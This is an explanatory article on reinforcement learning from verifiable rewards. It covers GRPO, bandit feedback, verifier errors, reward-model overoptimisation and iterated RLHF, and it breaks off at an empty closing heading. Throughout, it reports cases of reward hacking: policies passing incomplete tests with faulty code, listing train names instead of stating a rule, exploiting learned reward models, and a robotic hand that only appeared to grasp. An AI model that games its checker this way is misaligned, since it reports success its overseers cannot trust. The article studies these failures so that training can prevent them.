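# Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards: ground-truth bandit feedback or a frozen proxy?

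## How reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards works

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on scores from a program that checks its answers, for instance by running unit tests on code or comparing a final number with an answer key. Researchers disagree about whether these scores correct the model's mistakes, as payouts correct a gambler trying slot machines, or are a fixed proxy for the real task that the model can learn to exploit.

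Reward hacking here means that the checker's score rises while performance on the intended task stalls or falls. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites an earlier survey that presents RLVR as almost free of reward hacking, on the grounds that a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. The review also collects experiments in which a model found a flaw in its checker and the model's real performance collapsed.

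The policy is the model being trained, which defines a probability distribution over possible responses to any prompt. The verifier is the program that scores each response during training, and it is sometimes itself a language model.

### The training loop

Training starts from a model that can already solve some of the problems some of the time. Suppose the prompt is "What is the probability that a fair die shows an even number?" and the answer key is "1/2". The model writes several responses, which differ because it samples its words at random. The verifier extracts the final answer from each response and scores it 1 if it matches the key and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make responses that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. The adjusted model writes the responses for the next round.

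The best-documented large run, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), followed this pattern closely. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a pretrained model by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples from people. The run lasted 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 responses per question. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. In addition to the 0 or 1 for correctness, the reward included an equally weighted bonus for putting the reasoning inside designated tags.

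The comparison within the group is the core of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek used. Take a group of G responses with scores r₁ to r_G, and write r̄ for the average of those scores and s for their standard deviation. The advantage of response i is then

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Suppose the policy writes four responses to the die question and one passes. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √0.1875, about 0.433. The passing response gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failing response gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The four advantages sum to zero.

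These numbers enter the quantity that the update raises, which for one question is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(w_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(w_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$$

Here w_i is the probability of response i under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. At the start of an update every w_i equals 1, and the gradient pushes the log-probability of each response up or down in proportion to its advantage. The clipping removes the incentive to move a response's probability too far in one update. The last term, scaled by β, penalises the policy for drifting from a reference model. In its run, DeepSeek set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty constrained the policy only weakly.

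If all four responses fail, or all four pass, every score equals the mean and the group contributes no gradient from the reward. Gupta and Joshi note that such groups are common even when the verifier makes no mistakes. A policy that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail every attempt in 81% of groups of four and 44% of groups of sixteen. Many developers therefore filter their problems first, and Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a common practice of keeping only those that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

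Dividing by the standard deviation also gives rare successes more weight. One pass in a group of sixteen gets an advantage of about +3.87, more than twice the advantage for one pass in four. The advantage does not depend on how a response passed, which matters a lot when the verifier can be wrong.

### Where the method came from

The name dates from November 2024, when the Allen Institute for AI published *Tulu 3*, an open recipe for turning a pretrained model into an assistant. The method replaced the reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard recipe since ChatGPT. In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, developers train a neural network called a reward model to predict their choices, and the policy then learns to score well on that network. According to Lambert's textbook, InstructGPT, OpenAI's early example, used about 10,000 examples to teach the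 question-and-answer format, 33,000 prompts for the reward model, and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

The Allen Institute's team kept the RLHF objective, including the penalty for drift, but replaced the reward model with a verification function that returned 10 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. Under GRPO, using 10 rather than 1 would make no difference, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale. The team used about 30,000 prompts covering school word problems, competition mathematics, and instructions with constraints that a program can check. It ran this stage last, after tuning on preference data. It used an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network to estimate the expected score, whereas GRPO uses the group average. The gains were modest. On GSM8K, the set of school word problems, the model with 8 billion parameters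 improved from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the one with 70 billion stayed at 93.5%, probably because it had little room to improve.

The team described RLVR as a simpler form of existing work. Lambert traces that work to STaR and TRICE, which used known correct answers in 2022 and 2023 to train models to reason in steps, and to VinePPO, which gave pass-or-fail rewards on mathematics problems. Other groups had trained models using the results of running code.

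DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) with a learned reward model rather than a verifier. The model scored 64 responses to each question. GRPO's designers thought the group comparison suited reward models in particular, since those are trained on comparisons between responses to the same question. A year later, DeepSeek combined GRPO with rule-based checks and dropped the learned reward model for mathematics, code and logic. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that policies had hacked neural reward models in large runs and that retraining those models during training took a lot of compute. For general requests, where no program can check the answer, DeepSeek kept reward models but used them only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in its last reinforcement-learning stage.

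From early on, the case for verifiers rested partly on a contrast with reward models, which a policy can overoptimise. According to Lambert, many developers of reasoning models later removed the penalty for drift altogether, partly because the reward now seemed less prone to over-optimisation. Whether the reward deserves that trust depends on what kind of feedback it gives, which the example of a gambler can help explain.

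### Why a single-answer task is a contextual bandit

A bandit problem is named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payouts, pulls one arm at a time, and learns only what that arm paid. *OLIVIA* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, gives the standard definition of a contextual bandit, in which the learner observes a context (information about the current round), picks an action, and sees only that action's reward. Feedback limited to the chosen action is called bandit feedback.

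RLVR on single-answer tasks fits the definition of a contextual bandit. The prompt is the context, the whole response is the arm (the option tried), and the verifier's score is the reward. The response does not affect which prompt comes next, so only the change in the weights carries over from one round to the next. *REBEL* (2024), which proposes an algorithm for this setting, also treats the entire response as a single arm and notes that the number of arms grows exponentially with the response's length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments from which models build text), there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, so the policy will only ever try a tiny fraction of them.

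Sampling sixteen responses to a prompt amounts to sixteen bandit pulls in the same context. The algorithm can compare those responses, but it gets no feedback on responses the policy did not write. Even if the verifier has the full answer key, the policy receives only a pass or a fail. Training on model solutions would show the policy what a good solution looks like, but here the policy has to sample one before it can learn anything from the score.

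The gambler, unlike the policy, returns to the same few machines many times. DeepSeek's run went through its questions only 1.6 times in total, and the Allen Institute's experiments about 13 times, so much of what a policy learns about one prompt has to come from similar prompts, through the weights they share.

The bandit framing fits less well when an agent takes many steps, because each action changes what the agent sees next. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) and *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) both model such tasks as multi-step decision problems with a partly hidden state.

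The bandit form does not, however, distinguish RLVR from RLHF. A statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), notes that many RLHF methods also treat training as a contextual bandit, and in *REBEL* the reward may come from a fixed metric or a learned model. A policy trained on a reward model also receives a score only for the response it tried. If trying things out corrects mistakes under RLVR but not under RLHF, the source of the score must explain the difference.

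### Verifier reward and intended reward

A slot machine pays the gambler in money, which is what the gambler wants. In RLVR, training raises the verifier reward, which is the score the program gives a response. The designers want to raise the intended reward, which is the score the response would get from a judge who applied their actual purpose without error. Training has no access to the intended reward. If the designers had a perfect measure of it that was easy to compute, they would use that as the verifier.

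A verifier can make two kinds of error. One is a false positive, where it accepts a response that fails the intended task. The typical case, according to *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026), is code that passes the available tests but fails on inputs those tests omit. For example, a prompt might ask for a function that returns the largest number in a list, while every test list contains only positive numbers. A program that starts with a running maximum of 0 and replaces it whenever it meets a larger number will pass every test, but given the list −3, −1 it returns 0 instead of −1.

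A false negative occurs when the verifier rejects a response that does the intended task. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a checker that compares answers as strings, and so may mark "0.5" wrong when the answer key has "1/2".

The GRPO formula does not correct either error. If one of the three rejected responses to the die question had ended in "0.5", a sound verifier would have passed two of the four responses, giving those two advantages of +1 and the others −1. String comparison passes only the "1/2" response, which gets +1.73, while the "0.5" response gets −0.58, the same as the two wrong ones. The update therefore makes a correct response less likely only because of its notation. Similarly, if the policy writes four programs for the list problem, of which one is right, one is the faulty program that starts from 0, and two crash, the right program and the faulty one both get +1.

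Moya and colleagues make the general argument that when a verifier scores responses 0 or 1, the expected reward is the probability that it accepts a response, averaged over prompts. Replacing correct responses with false positives leaves this reward unchanged if the acceptance rate stays the same, so the objective does not favor one over the other.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a verifier's false-positive rate as the probability that a wrong response scores 1, and its false-negative rate as the probability that a right response scores 0. Both rates vary widely between kinds of verifier. The false-positive rate is a share of the wrong responses, not of the rewarded ones, so a low rate doesn't guarantee that most rewarded responses are right. For example, if only 5 responses in 100 are right, a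 verifier that accepts all 5 and has a false-positive rate of 5% will also accept about 5 of the 95 wrong ones, so about half of the responses it rewards will be wrong.

Both rates also depend on what the designers intend, which is less settled than the formulas suggest. Most work on mathematics assumes the designers intend to reward a correct final answer. Gupta and Joshi point out that this is a choice. If the designers want valid reasoning, a response that reaches "1/2" through two mistakes that cancel out is also a false positive, and a checker that reads only the final answer will always accept it.

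## Why trying an option corrects a bandit learner but not a frozen reward model

A gambler who overrates a slot machine keeps playing it and gradually learns from the payouts that it is worse than it seemed. This self-correction, in which trying an overrated option yields evidence that lowers its rating, requires four things.

- The error lies in the learner's own estimate of the option.
- The learner tries the option.
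- The reward it observes has the intended value as its mean.
- The learner revises its estimate in light of that reward.

The condition applies to the mean, so individual rewards can vary by chance. A machine worth 0.5 per pull might pay 1 half the time and nothing otherwise. No single pull pays 0.5, but the average of many pulls comes close to it.

### A learner that overrates one of two options

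Suppose options A and B are worth 0.5 and 0.6 per trial. The learner rates B correctly at 0.6 but rates A at 0.9, and it always picks the option with the higher rating. Suppose also that it gives its starting rating of A the weight of ten past trials. After m trials of A that each return the true value, its rating of A is

$$\frac{10 \times 0.9 + 0.5\,m}{10 + m}$$

This rating is 0.7 after ten trials and 0.6 after thirty. One more trial takes it below 0.6, and the learner moves to B. Trials of B return 0.6, so it stays there. The learner lost 0.1 per trial over the 31 trials before it switched. Giving the starting rating more weight would have delayed the switch but not prevented it.

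Now freeze the rating of A at 0.9. The learner picks A on the first trial and on every trial after that, because nothing it observes enters the comparison between 0.9 and 0.6. It earns 0.5 each time and loses 0.1 per trial for good. (It also stays with A if the payout itself is wrong, as when a fixed verifier pays 0.9 for A, because revising the estimate then only confirms it.)

### Why underrated options can escape correction

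Suppose instead that the learner correctly rates A at 0.5 but rates B, which is worth 0.6, at only 0.3. It picks A, observes 0.5 and picks A again, so it never collects any evidence about B. Underrating an option therefore prevents the trials that would correct the error, unlike overrating, which leads to them.

Bad luck alone can leave a learner stuck on the worse option. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) describes a textbook case in which the learner always picks the option with the best current estimate. Each option gives a reward of 0 or 1, and the learner starts by trying each once. If the better option gives 0 and the other gives 1, the learner never returns to the better one, because its average stays at 0 while the other's average includes that first 1 and stays above 0. If the options have average rewards of 0.5 and 0.6, the probability of this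 start is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so one learner in five gets stuck on the worse option from the outset.

Such a learner can still succeed if it knows how the options' values are related. If it knows that the two values add up to 1.1, then learning that A is worth 0.5 also shows that B is worth 0.6. Slivkins and colleagues prove that the greedy learner succeeds in the long run exactly when the true value of any inferior option is enough to show that it is inferior. Otherwise there is a "decoy", a different assignment of values, consistent with everything the learner knows about the problem, in which some inferior option has its true value and yet is the best one. The learner then has some chance, possibly very small, of settling on that option forever. The main theorem assumes a finite set of possible reward functions that includes the true one. For several standard structures, including rewards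 that are linear in the option's features, the greedy learner can fail on almost every problem. When contexts vary from round to round, it sometimes succeeds, but this seems to require diverse contexts and a simple form of reward function.

A language model is not greedy in this strict sense, because it samples its responses. But sampling rarely produces responses to which the policy gives a very low probability. If one approach to a problem has a probability of 1 in 1,000, it will appear in only about 1.6% of groups of sixteen responses. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) argues that, in learning from human preferences too, a policy that relies on random sampling may never try the best response if it gives that response a small probability. So even where trying things out works as it does for the gambler, it is much better at discouraging bad responses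 the policy often writes than at finding good ones it rarely writes.

### The learned reward model as a frozen proxy

In RLHF, developers usually fit the reward model r to human comparisons on the assumption that the probability of a person preferring response y₁ to response y₂ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(y_2) - r(y_1)}}$$

A response that scores one point higher than another should therefore win about 73% of comparisons. Once the fit is good enough, the developers freeze the reward model and train the policy to score higher on it. The reward model is then a frozen proxy, a stand-in for the intended reward that stays fixed while the policy trains.

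Suppose the reward model gives too much credit to long answers. The policy tries a long, padded answer and receives the inflated score. No person reads the answer, so training gets no evidence that it is poor. In the two-option example, the reward model corresponds to the 0.9 rating of A, and the policy's trials of A also return 0.9. Trying A again can't correct the rating, because the score comes from that same mistaken rating.

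Yet the mistake is still an estimation error, because the developers could ask people who would judge the padded answer correctly. The frozen reward model is therefore a correctable proxy that developers have stopped correcting because of the cost.

Freezing the reward model also does more harm the longer training goes on. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Flip Side of RLHF* that the reward model learns from a fixed set of responses while the policy keeps changing. As the policy's responses drift away from that set, the reward model becomes less accurate on the responses the policy produces most often, and training amplifies those errors.

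### How much a frozen proxy costs

Measuring this damage requires the intended reward, and human judgments are too expensive to collect at every stage of many training runs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they defined as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the response it scored higher. They used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies from the GPT-3 family against a frozen proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

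The gold score rose at first, peaked, and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, the curve that fitted best was

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here R is the policy's average gold score, with its value at the start of training set to zero. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the initial one. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, so d shows how far the policy has moved. The coefficient α sets the gain in gold score that comes with distance, and β sets how much the proxy's errors reduce that gain as the distance grows. Both are fitted to the data and can depend on the proxy's size and how much data it was trained on. The formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope would be infinite.

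The gold score peaks at a distance of d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd, and the policy should have stopped there. It returns to its starting value at e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, values chosen only for easy arithmetic, the gold score peaks at about 1.36 when d is 2.72, and the whole gain is gone when d reaches 7.39. The proxy score is still rising at that point, so monitoring it would not reveal the loss.

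Larger proxies had a smaller β, while α for reinforcement learning stayed almost constant across proxy sizes. More data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Increasing the policy from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the distance from the initial policy at which the gold score peaked. Penalizing drift from the initial policy did not measurably raise the gold score at any given distance. The penalty worked much like stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend on their settings.

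Gao and colleagues linked the two coefficients to different versions of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They connected the α term with the loss caused by random noise. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent random error of equal variance. Selecting responses with high proxy scores then favors lucky errors as much as quality, so only half of any gain in proxy score is a gain in gold score. If noise were the only problem, the gold score would still never fall.

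The β term instead mostly reflects the policy leaving the region where the proxy's training data came from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may reward length without limit, even where extra words no longer help. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" gives this as the expected main reason the gold score eventually fell.

### What fresh labels restore

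If the trouble is that nobody revises the estimate, the obvious remedy is to stop training from time to time, collect new human comparisons on the responses the policy now writes, and refit the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict what this would achieve. Suppose the policy covers the total distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each. Each round covers a distance of d/k and adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) to the gold score. Adding up the k rounds gives

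$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

Retraining therefore adds β·d·log k to the final gold score. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single round covering d = 7.39 ends with a gold score of zero, while four rounds covering the same total distance end at about 5.1. Retraining recovers the score lost when the policy moves outside the region where the proxy was trained. It does not change the α term or recover the score lost to noise, since on this account each new reward model is as noisy as the last.

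The derivation assumes that α and β are the same in every round and that the distances covered in separate rounds add up. Gao and colleagues did not run the repeated training, and they said the result could hold only up to some number of rounds. This is because the logarithm of k grows without limit, so splitting the same distance into ever shorter rounds would give an unlimited gold score. Short rounds also depend on the part of the curve near the start, where it probably fails.

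Researchers were updating reward models during training before RLHF was applied to language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. While the agent acted, people compared video clips of its behaviour one or two seconds long, and the reward model kept learning from all the comparisons so far. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. When the researchers collected labels only at the start, an agent playing Pong developed odd behaviour. They concluded that collecting feedback throughout training improves performance and prevents the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

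### Repeated retraining in simulation

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the idea directly with small open models. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters again stood in for people. In each of four rounds, the current policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled them. A new proxy with 70 or 160 million parameters was trained on the labels, and a policy with about 410 million parameters was then trained against that proxy. They ran most experiments with eight random seeds.

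The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at the same distances, regardless of how old and new labels were combined. Most of the improvement came early, and for most methods the gains levelled off after about three rounds. Fresh labels therefore reduced overoptimisation, as the theory of self-correction suggests they should, but a small amount remained after the fourth round under every design tested.

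The choice of training labels and the choice of starting policy both mattered a great deal. Training each new reward model on all the labels collected so far worked better than using only the latest ones, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that more data reduces overoptimisation. Restarting from the original policy each round was the safest option. Continuing from the previous round's policy worked badly. After that policy had overoptimised twice, its average gold score never rose above zero again, even though the reward model had improved.

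The failure to recover shows that correcting the reward model does not automatically correct the policy. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of entropy, meaning that long training had concentrated the policy's probability on a narrow range of responses. Such a policy rarely tries anything else, so the reward model rarely scores the alternatives, even though it would now rate them correctly. The underrated-option problem therefore recurs in the policy. The finding also limits where the retraining formula applies, because the formula describes rounds that each continue from the last and add to the distance covered, whereas the approach that worked best in the simulation returned the policy to its starting point each round.

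### Updating the reward model continuously

If retraining between rounds helps, shorter rounds might help more. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines online RLHF with rounds of a single comparison. The current policy answers a new prompt twice, a person picks the better answer, and the comparison joins a growing dataset. The reward model and the policy then both update, so the learner can again find out what an option is worth by trying it.

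*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the recent tests, in which Google DeepMind trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters in four ways. The simplest, offline RLHF, collected all its comparisons from the initial policy, fitted the reward model once and then trained the policy. The second method refitted the reward model and retrained the policy after every 25,600 comparisons. The third, an online method, adjusted both models after every 64 comparisons. The fourth also updated continuously, but it selected which responses to compare. For each prompt it sampled sixteen responses, used an ensemble of 100 small networks to predict which of any two a person would prefer, and requested a comparison of the pair on which the networks' predictions varied the most.

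The last method did best, matching with fewer than 20,000 comparisons what offline RLHF achieved with 200,000. The researchers also project that, at a million labels, it would need a thousand times fewer than offline RLHF, but that figure extends fitted curves far beyond the data. The results support two separate claims, that keeping the estimate up to date helps and that collecting comparisons of the responses on which it is least certain also helps. Those are not necessarily the responses the policy prefers. The method can still only collect comparisons of responses the policy writes, a limit that *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, notes for online preference methods generally.

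Asghari and colleagues report that, with continuous updating, earlier online methods improve for a while and then "tank". In the policy update, each pair of responses originally produced two opposite signals, one for the preferred response and one for the other, which cancel out. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive constant to every signal, which makes the sampled responses slightly more probable on balance. This was enough to stop the collapse without lowering the learning rate.

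The online methods also differ in how they treat untried options. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* describes a procedure that makes the reward estimate deliberately optimistic. When fitting the reward model, it adds a term favouring models under which the best achievable policy would score higher. An optimistic estimate is likely to err by rating options too high, and the policy will then try those options and reveal the error, whereas it might never try an option rated too low.

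### When revising the estimate is not enough

Fresh labels can also fail to correct a reward model that cannot fit them. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) point out that in repeated retraining, the policy determines the reward model's training data. When the policy exploits a weakness in the reward model, the next reward model learns mostly from the exploitative responses, which can reinforce the error. They call this alignment collapse. In a small simulation where they knew the true reward, a policy trained in the standard way moved towards the best response and then drifted away. This was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward, and giving it more capacity helped a lot.

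That explains why the proofs about greedy learners assume that the learner can represent the true reward function. Without that assumption, revising its estimate doesn't guarantee that the learner will reach the right answer. Gauthier and colleagues propose adjusting the policy's reward for a response according to how much training the reward model on that response would change its score. An overrated response gets a lower reward, because training on its labels would lower its score. On a language model with about one billion parameters, computing this adjustment from the true preferences beat standard retraining in 440 comparisons, lost in 256 and tied in 121. A more practical version, which estimated the adjustment from successive reward models, won 242, lost 201 and tied 374. They describe these language-model tests as a proof of concept.

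A reward model can also be revised without new labels. Wang and colleagues update theirs from the policy's own responses. For each prompt, the reward model estimates the average score to expect, and training then raises the scores of responses above that average and lowers the scores of those below it. Average accuracy over six reward-model benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, and policies trained on the improved model also did better. The method avoids the expense of new human comparisons, which is an obstacle to revising reward models. DeepSeek also cited the compute needed to retrain them as one reason for preferring rule-based checks. However, if the reward model overrates a padded answer, that answer will tend to score above the average, and the update will raise its score further. Because the update uses no outside evidence of what people want, it can sharpen the reward model where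 it is already accurate but gives no way to detect its systematic mistakes.

New human labels supply outside evidence, but they are only as accurate as the people who give them. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, Wolf and colleagues and Asghari and colleagues, the model that supplied the labels also defined success, so the labels matched the intended reward by construction. Gao and colleagues list this as the main limitation of their work. Their example is a robotic hand trained on human feedback, which learned to look as if it was grasping a ball because the people judging the video preferred what looked like a successful grasp. Asking them again about the same camera view would have produced the same answer, so refitting the reward model on their new labels would not have corrected the error.

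## What verifier rewards correct and what they leave uncorrected

RLVR replaces human judges, such as the people watching the robotic hand, with a program. Some researchers regard the program's score as ground truth and others as a frozen proxy. They agree on most of the facts about how training works, but disagree about how well the score measures what the designers want.

### The ground-truth reading

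The case for ground truth starts from the fact that the verifier checks the output instead of predicting whether it is correct. When a policy writes a sorting function, for example, the verifier runs it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) is an early statement of this view. DeepSeek required answers to some mathematics problems in a set format, such as inside a box, so that rules could check them, and it used a compiler and test cases for programming puzzles. It used such checks wherever possible because it considered them "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of training on rewards, researchers call these rewards verifiable because their criteria are clean.

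Verifiers of this kind also involve no fitted model. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that when a policy hacked the learned reward model for helpfulness, its performance on complex reasoning suffered. Gao and colleagues expected the policy's drift away from the reward model's training data to be the main reason their gold scores eventually fell. An answer checker has no training data, so this drift cannot occur.

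The third premise is that every attempt gets its own score. The training method PRIME relies on this. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that PRIME uses a learned model to reward the intermediate steps of a solution, and updates that model during training from pass-or-fail outcomes alone. A rule-based verifier provides those outcomes, so it serves the same purpose as fresh human comparisons in repeated RLHF. Gupta and Joshi report that PRIME's designers call exact matching against an answer key unhackable.

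Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) write in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* that verifiers provide "objective reward signals" when a program can check correctness. Gupta and Joshi cite this survey for the argument about compilers, but it also lists reward hacking among the persistent problems of reinforcement learning for language models in general.

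### The frozen-proxy reading

Researchers who hold the opposite view accept that the check actually runs, but they object that the scoring rule stays fixed during training and covers less than the designers want.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of a verifier accepting a response that fails the task. Its puzzles describe some trains, mark which ones travel east, and ask for a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The verifier runs the proposed rule as a logic program and checks that it labels every listed train correctly. A response that simply states "train 0 goes east" and continues down the list passes this check without containing a rule. This happens even though all three ground-truth premises hold, since the program really runs, nobody fitted it to data, and it scores every response anew.

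Helff and colleagues then trained two copies of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, for about 500 steps each, one against the verifier just described and the other against a stricter one. The stricter verifier renamed the trains before checking the rule, so a list of the old names failed but a real rule still worked. In the first run, the scores from the two verifiers rose together until about step 250. The training score then kept climbing while the stricter score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of a possible 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.

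Gupta and Joshi connect this to earlier research showing that a policy can exploit a reward that differs from the intended one. In their view, what is new in RLVR is that people often treat the proxy as exact.

### What a fresh score can correct

A frozen reward model scores every new response, just as a verifier does, so scoring each attempt does not distinguish the two. A reward model that overrates a padded answer would do so every time. New payouts correct a gambler's estimate of a slot machine only because they are right on average.

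The learner from the earlier example chooses between option A, worth 0.5 per trial, and option B, worth 0.6. Suppose A is a way of writing programs that produces a correct one half the time, and the tests also accept four out of five of the wrong ones. The average reward for A is then 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, so trials of A confirm a mistaken starting rating of 0.9. Sampling A can also mislead a learner that starts with the correct rating of 0.5 and gives it the weight of ten trials. After four trials with the average reward, its rating for A rises to 8.6 / 14, or about 0.61, and it wrongly prefers A to B.

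A policy's response probabilities amount to an estimate of which responses will pass, and fresh scores correct that estimate. If the policy often answers "1/3" to the question about the die, the verifier rejects that answer each time and its probability falls. This correction applies to every wrong response that the verifier rejects, but not to those it accepts.

A more substantial difference between the two kinds of reward is that verifier rewards do not use a fitted model. This removes errors that come from too little training data, and a test suite applies the same standard at step 10,000 as at step 1. But a test suite leaves out some inputs, and the policy can move towards programs that fail only on those. The tests that contained only positive numbers would have accepted the faulty list program at any stage of training.

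### What the verifier's score leaves out

Sort a policy's responses by whether the verifier accepts them and whether they are right. The accepted responses include every correct one except the false negatives, plus the false positives. The probability of a correct response is therefore

$$\text{intended value} = \text{verifier reward} - \Pr(\text{false positive}) + \Pr(\text{false negative})$$

These probabilities are shares of all the policy's responses, whereas each error rate that Cai and colleagues defined is a share of only the wrong responses or only the right ones. Moya and colleagues use this identity to work out what happens when a verifier makes both kinds of error.

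Suppose the verifier accepts 60 of 100 responses, 12 of them wrong, and rejects 8 that are right. Then 60 − 12 + 8 = 56 responses are right. After more training, the verifier accepts 75 of 100, 35 of them wrong, and rejects only 2 that are right, so 75 − 35 + 2 = 42 are right. The score recorded in training still rises from 60 to 75, because it counts accepted responses whether or not they are right.

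The reward can also rise because there are fewer false negatives. If the reference answer is "1/2" and the policy learns to write that instead of "0.5", a checker that compares strings will accept more of its answers. The reward goes up and the probability of a false negative goes down by the same amount, but the policy is no better at solving the problems.

The case for treating verifier rewards as ground truth is strongest when the verifier has no false positives. If the designers want only a correct final answer and the answer key is right, exact matching accepts no wrong answers. The reward is then a lower bound on the intended value, so a policy that scores 78% solves at least 78% of the problems. Exact matching is unhackable in this sense, but not if the designers also want valid reasoning.

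A fixed, incomplete verifier makes reward hacking possible, but even many false positives need not mislead training if the policy produces them at a constant rate, because the reward and the intended value then rise together. Gupta and Joshi describe one study in which leaky programming tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points but barely changed accuracy on held-out tests, and the probability of a false positive did not grow over 800 steps.

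### When false positives take over

Moya and colleagues worked out when false positives gain ground, in an idealised model of training. The weights move continuously along the exact gradient of the verifier reward, the verifier and the mix of prompts never change, and there are no false negatives. Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts a response. Let q be the hacked share, the fraction of accepted responses that are false positives. The probability of a correct response is then p(1 − q), and it changes at the rate

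$$(1-q)\,\dot p - p\,\dot q$$

where a dot marks a rate of change. The first part is the gain from higher acceptance, and the second is the loss as accepted responses shift towards false positives. In this idealised model, p never falls. Correctness falls exactly when the second part is larger than the first.

The next step is to find when q rises. Let s_G be the direction in which a small change to the weights would most increase the log-probability of producing a correct response. Let s_H be the same for false positives and s_N for rejected responses. The logarithm of the ratio of false positives to correct responses changes at the rate (s_H − s_G)·g, where g is the gradient of the verifier reward. That gradient pulls towards both accepted groups, weighted by their shares, and away from the rejected one:

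$$g = p(1-p)\,\big[(1-q)\,s_G + q\,s_H - s_N\big]$$

Combining the two shows that the hacked share grows exactly when

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\|s_H - s_G\|^2 > 0$$

Moya and colleagues call the second term hack bias. It is never negative, and it grows with q if the directions stay the same, because a policy that writes more false positives gets more of its reward from them. This could create a feedback loop, but the directions also change during training, so growth at one moment does not guarantee growth later.

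The first term, which they call correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive when the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours false positives over correct ones. In the list problem, suppose correct programs differ from crashing ones mainly in being simpler. Training will then favour simple programs, and the faulty program that starts from 0 may be even simpler than a correct one. If correct programs instead stand out because they handle unusual inputs, training will push against the faulty program, and the leakage will be negative.

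One experiment used an artificial problem with 8 prompts and 48 possible responses to each, so that every probability could be computed exactly. All runs began with an acceptance probability of 2/3. When the share of false positives (the hacked share) began at 10%, reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start. A second set of runs kept the starting share at 30%, with an initial hack bias of 1.2, and changed only the rejected responses. With a leakage of −3, correctness kept rising. With −1 it eventually fell, and with +1 it fell almost at once. Runs that start with the same acceptance rate and the same share of false positives can therefore end very differently, depending on the wrong answers the verifier rejects.

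### A worked case with three responses

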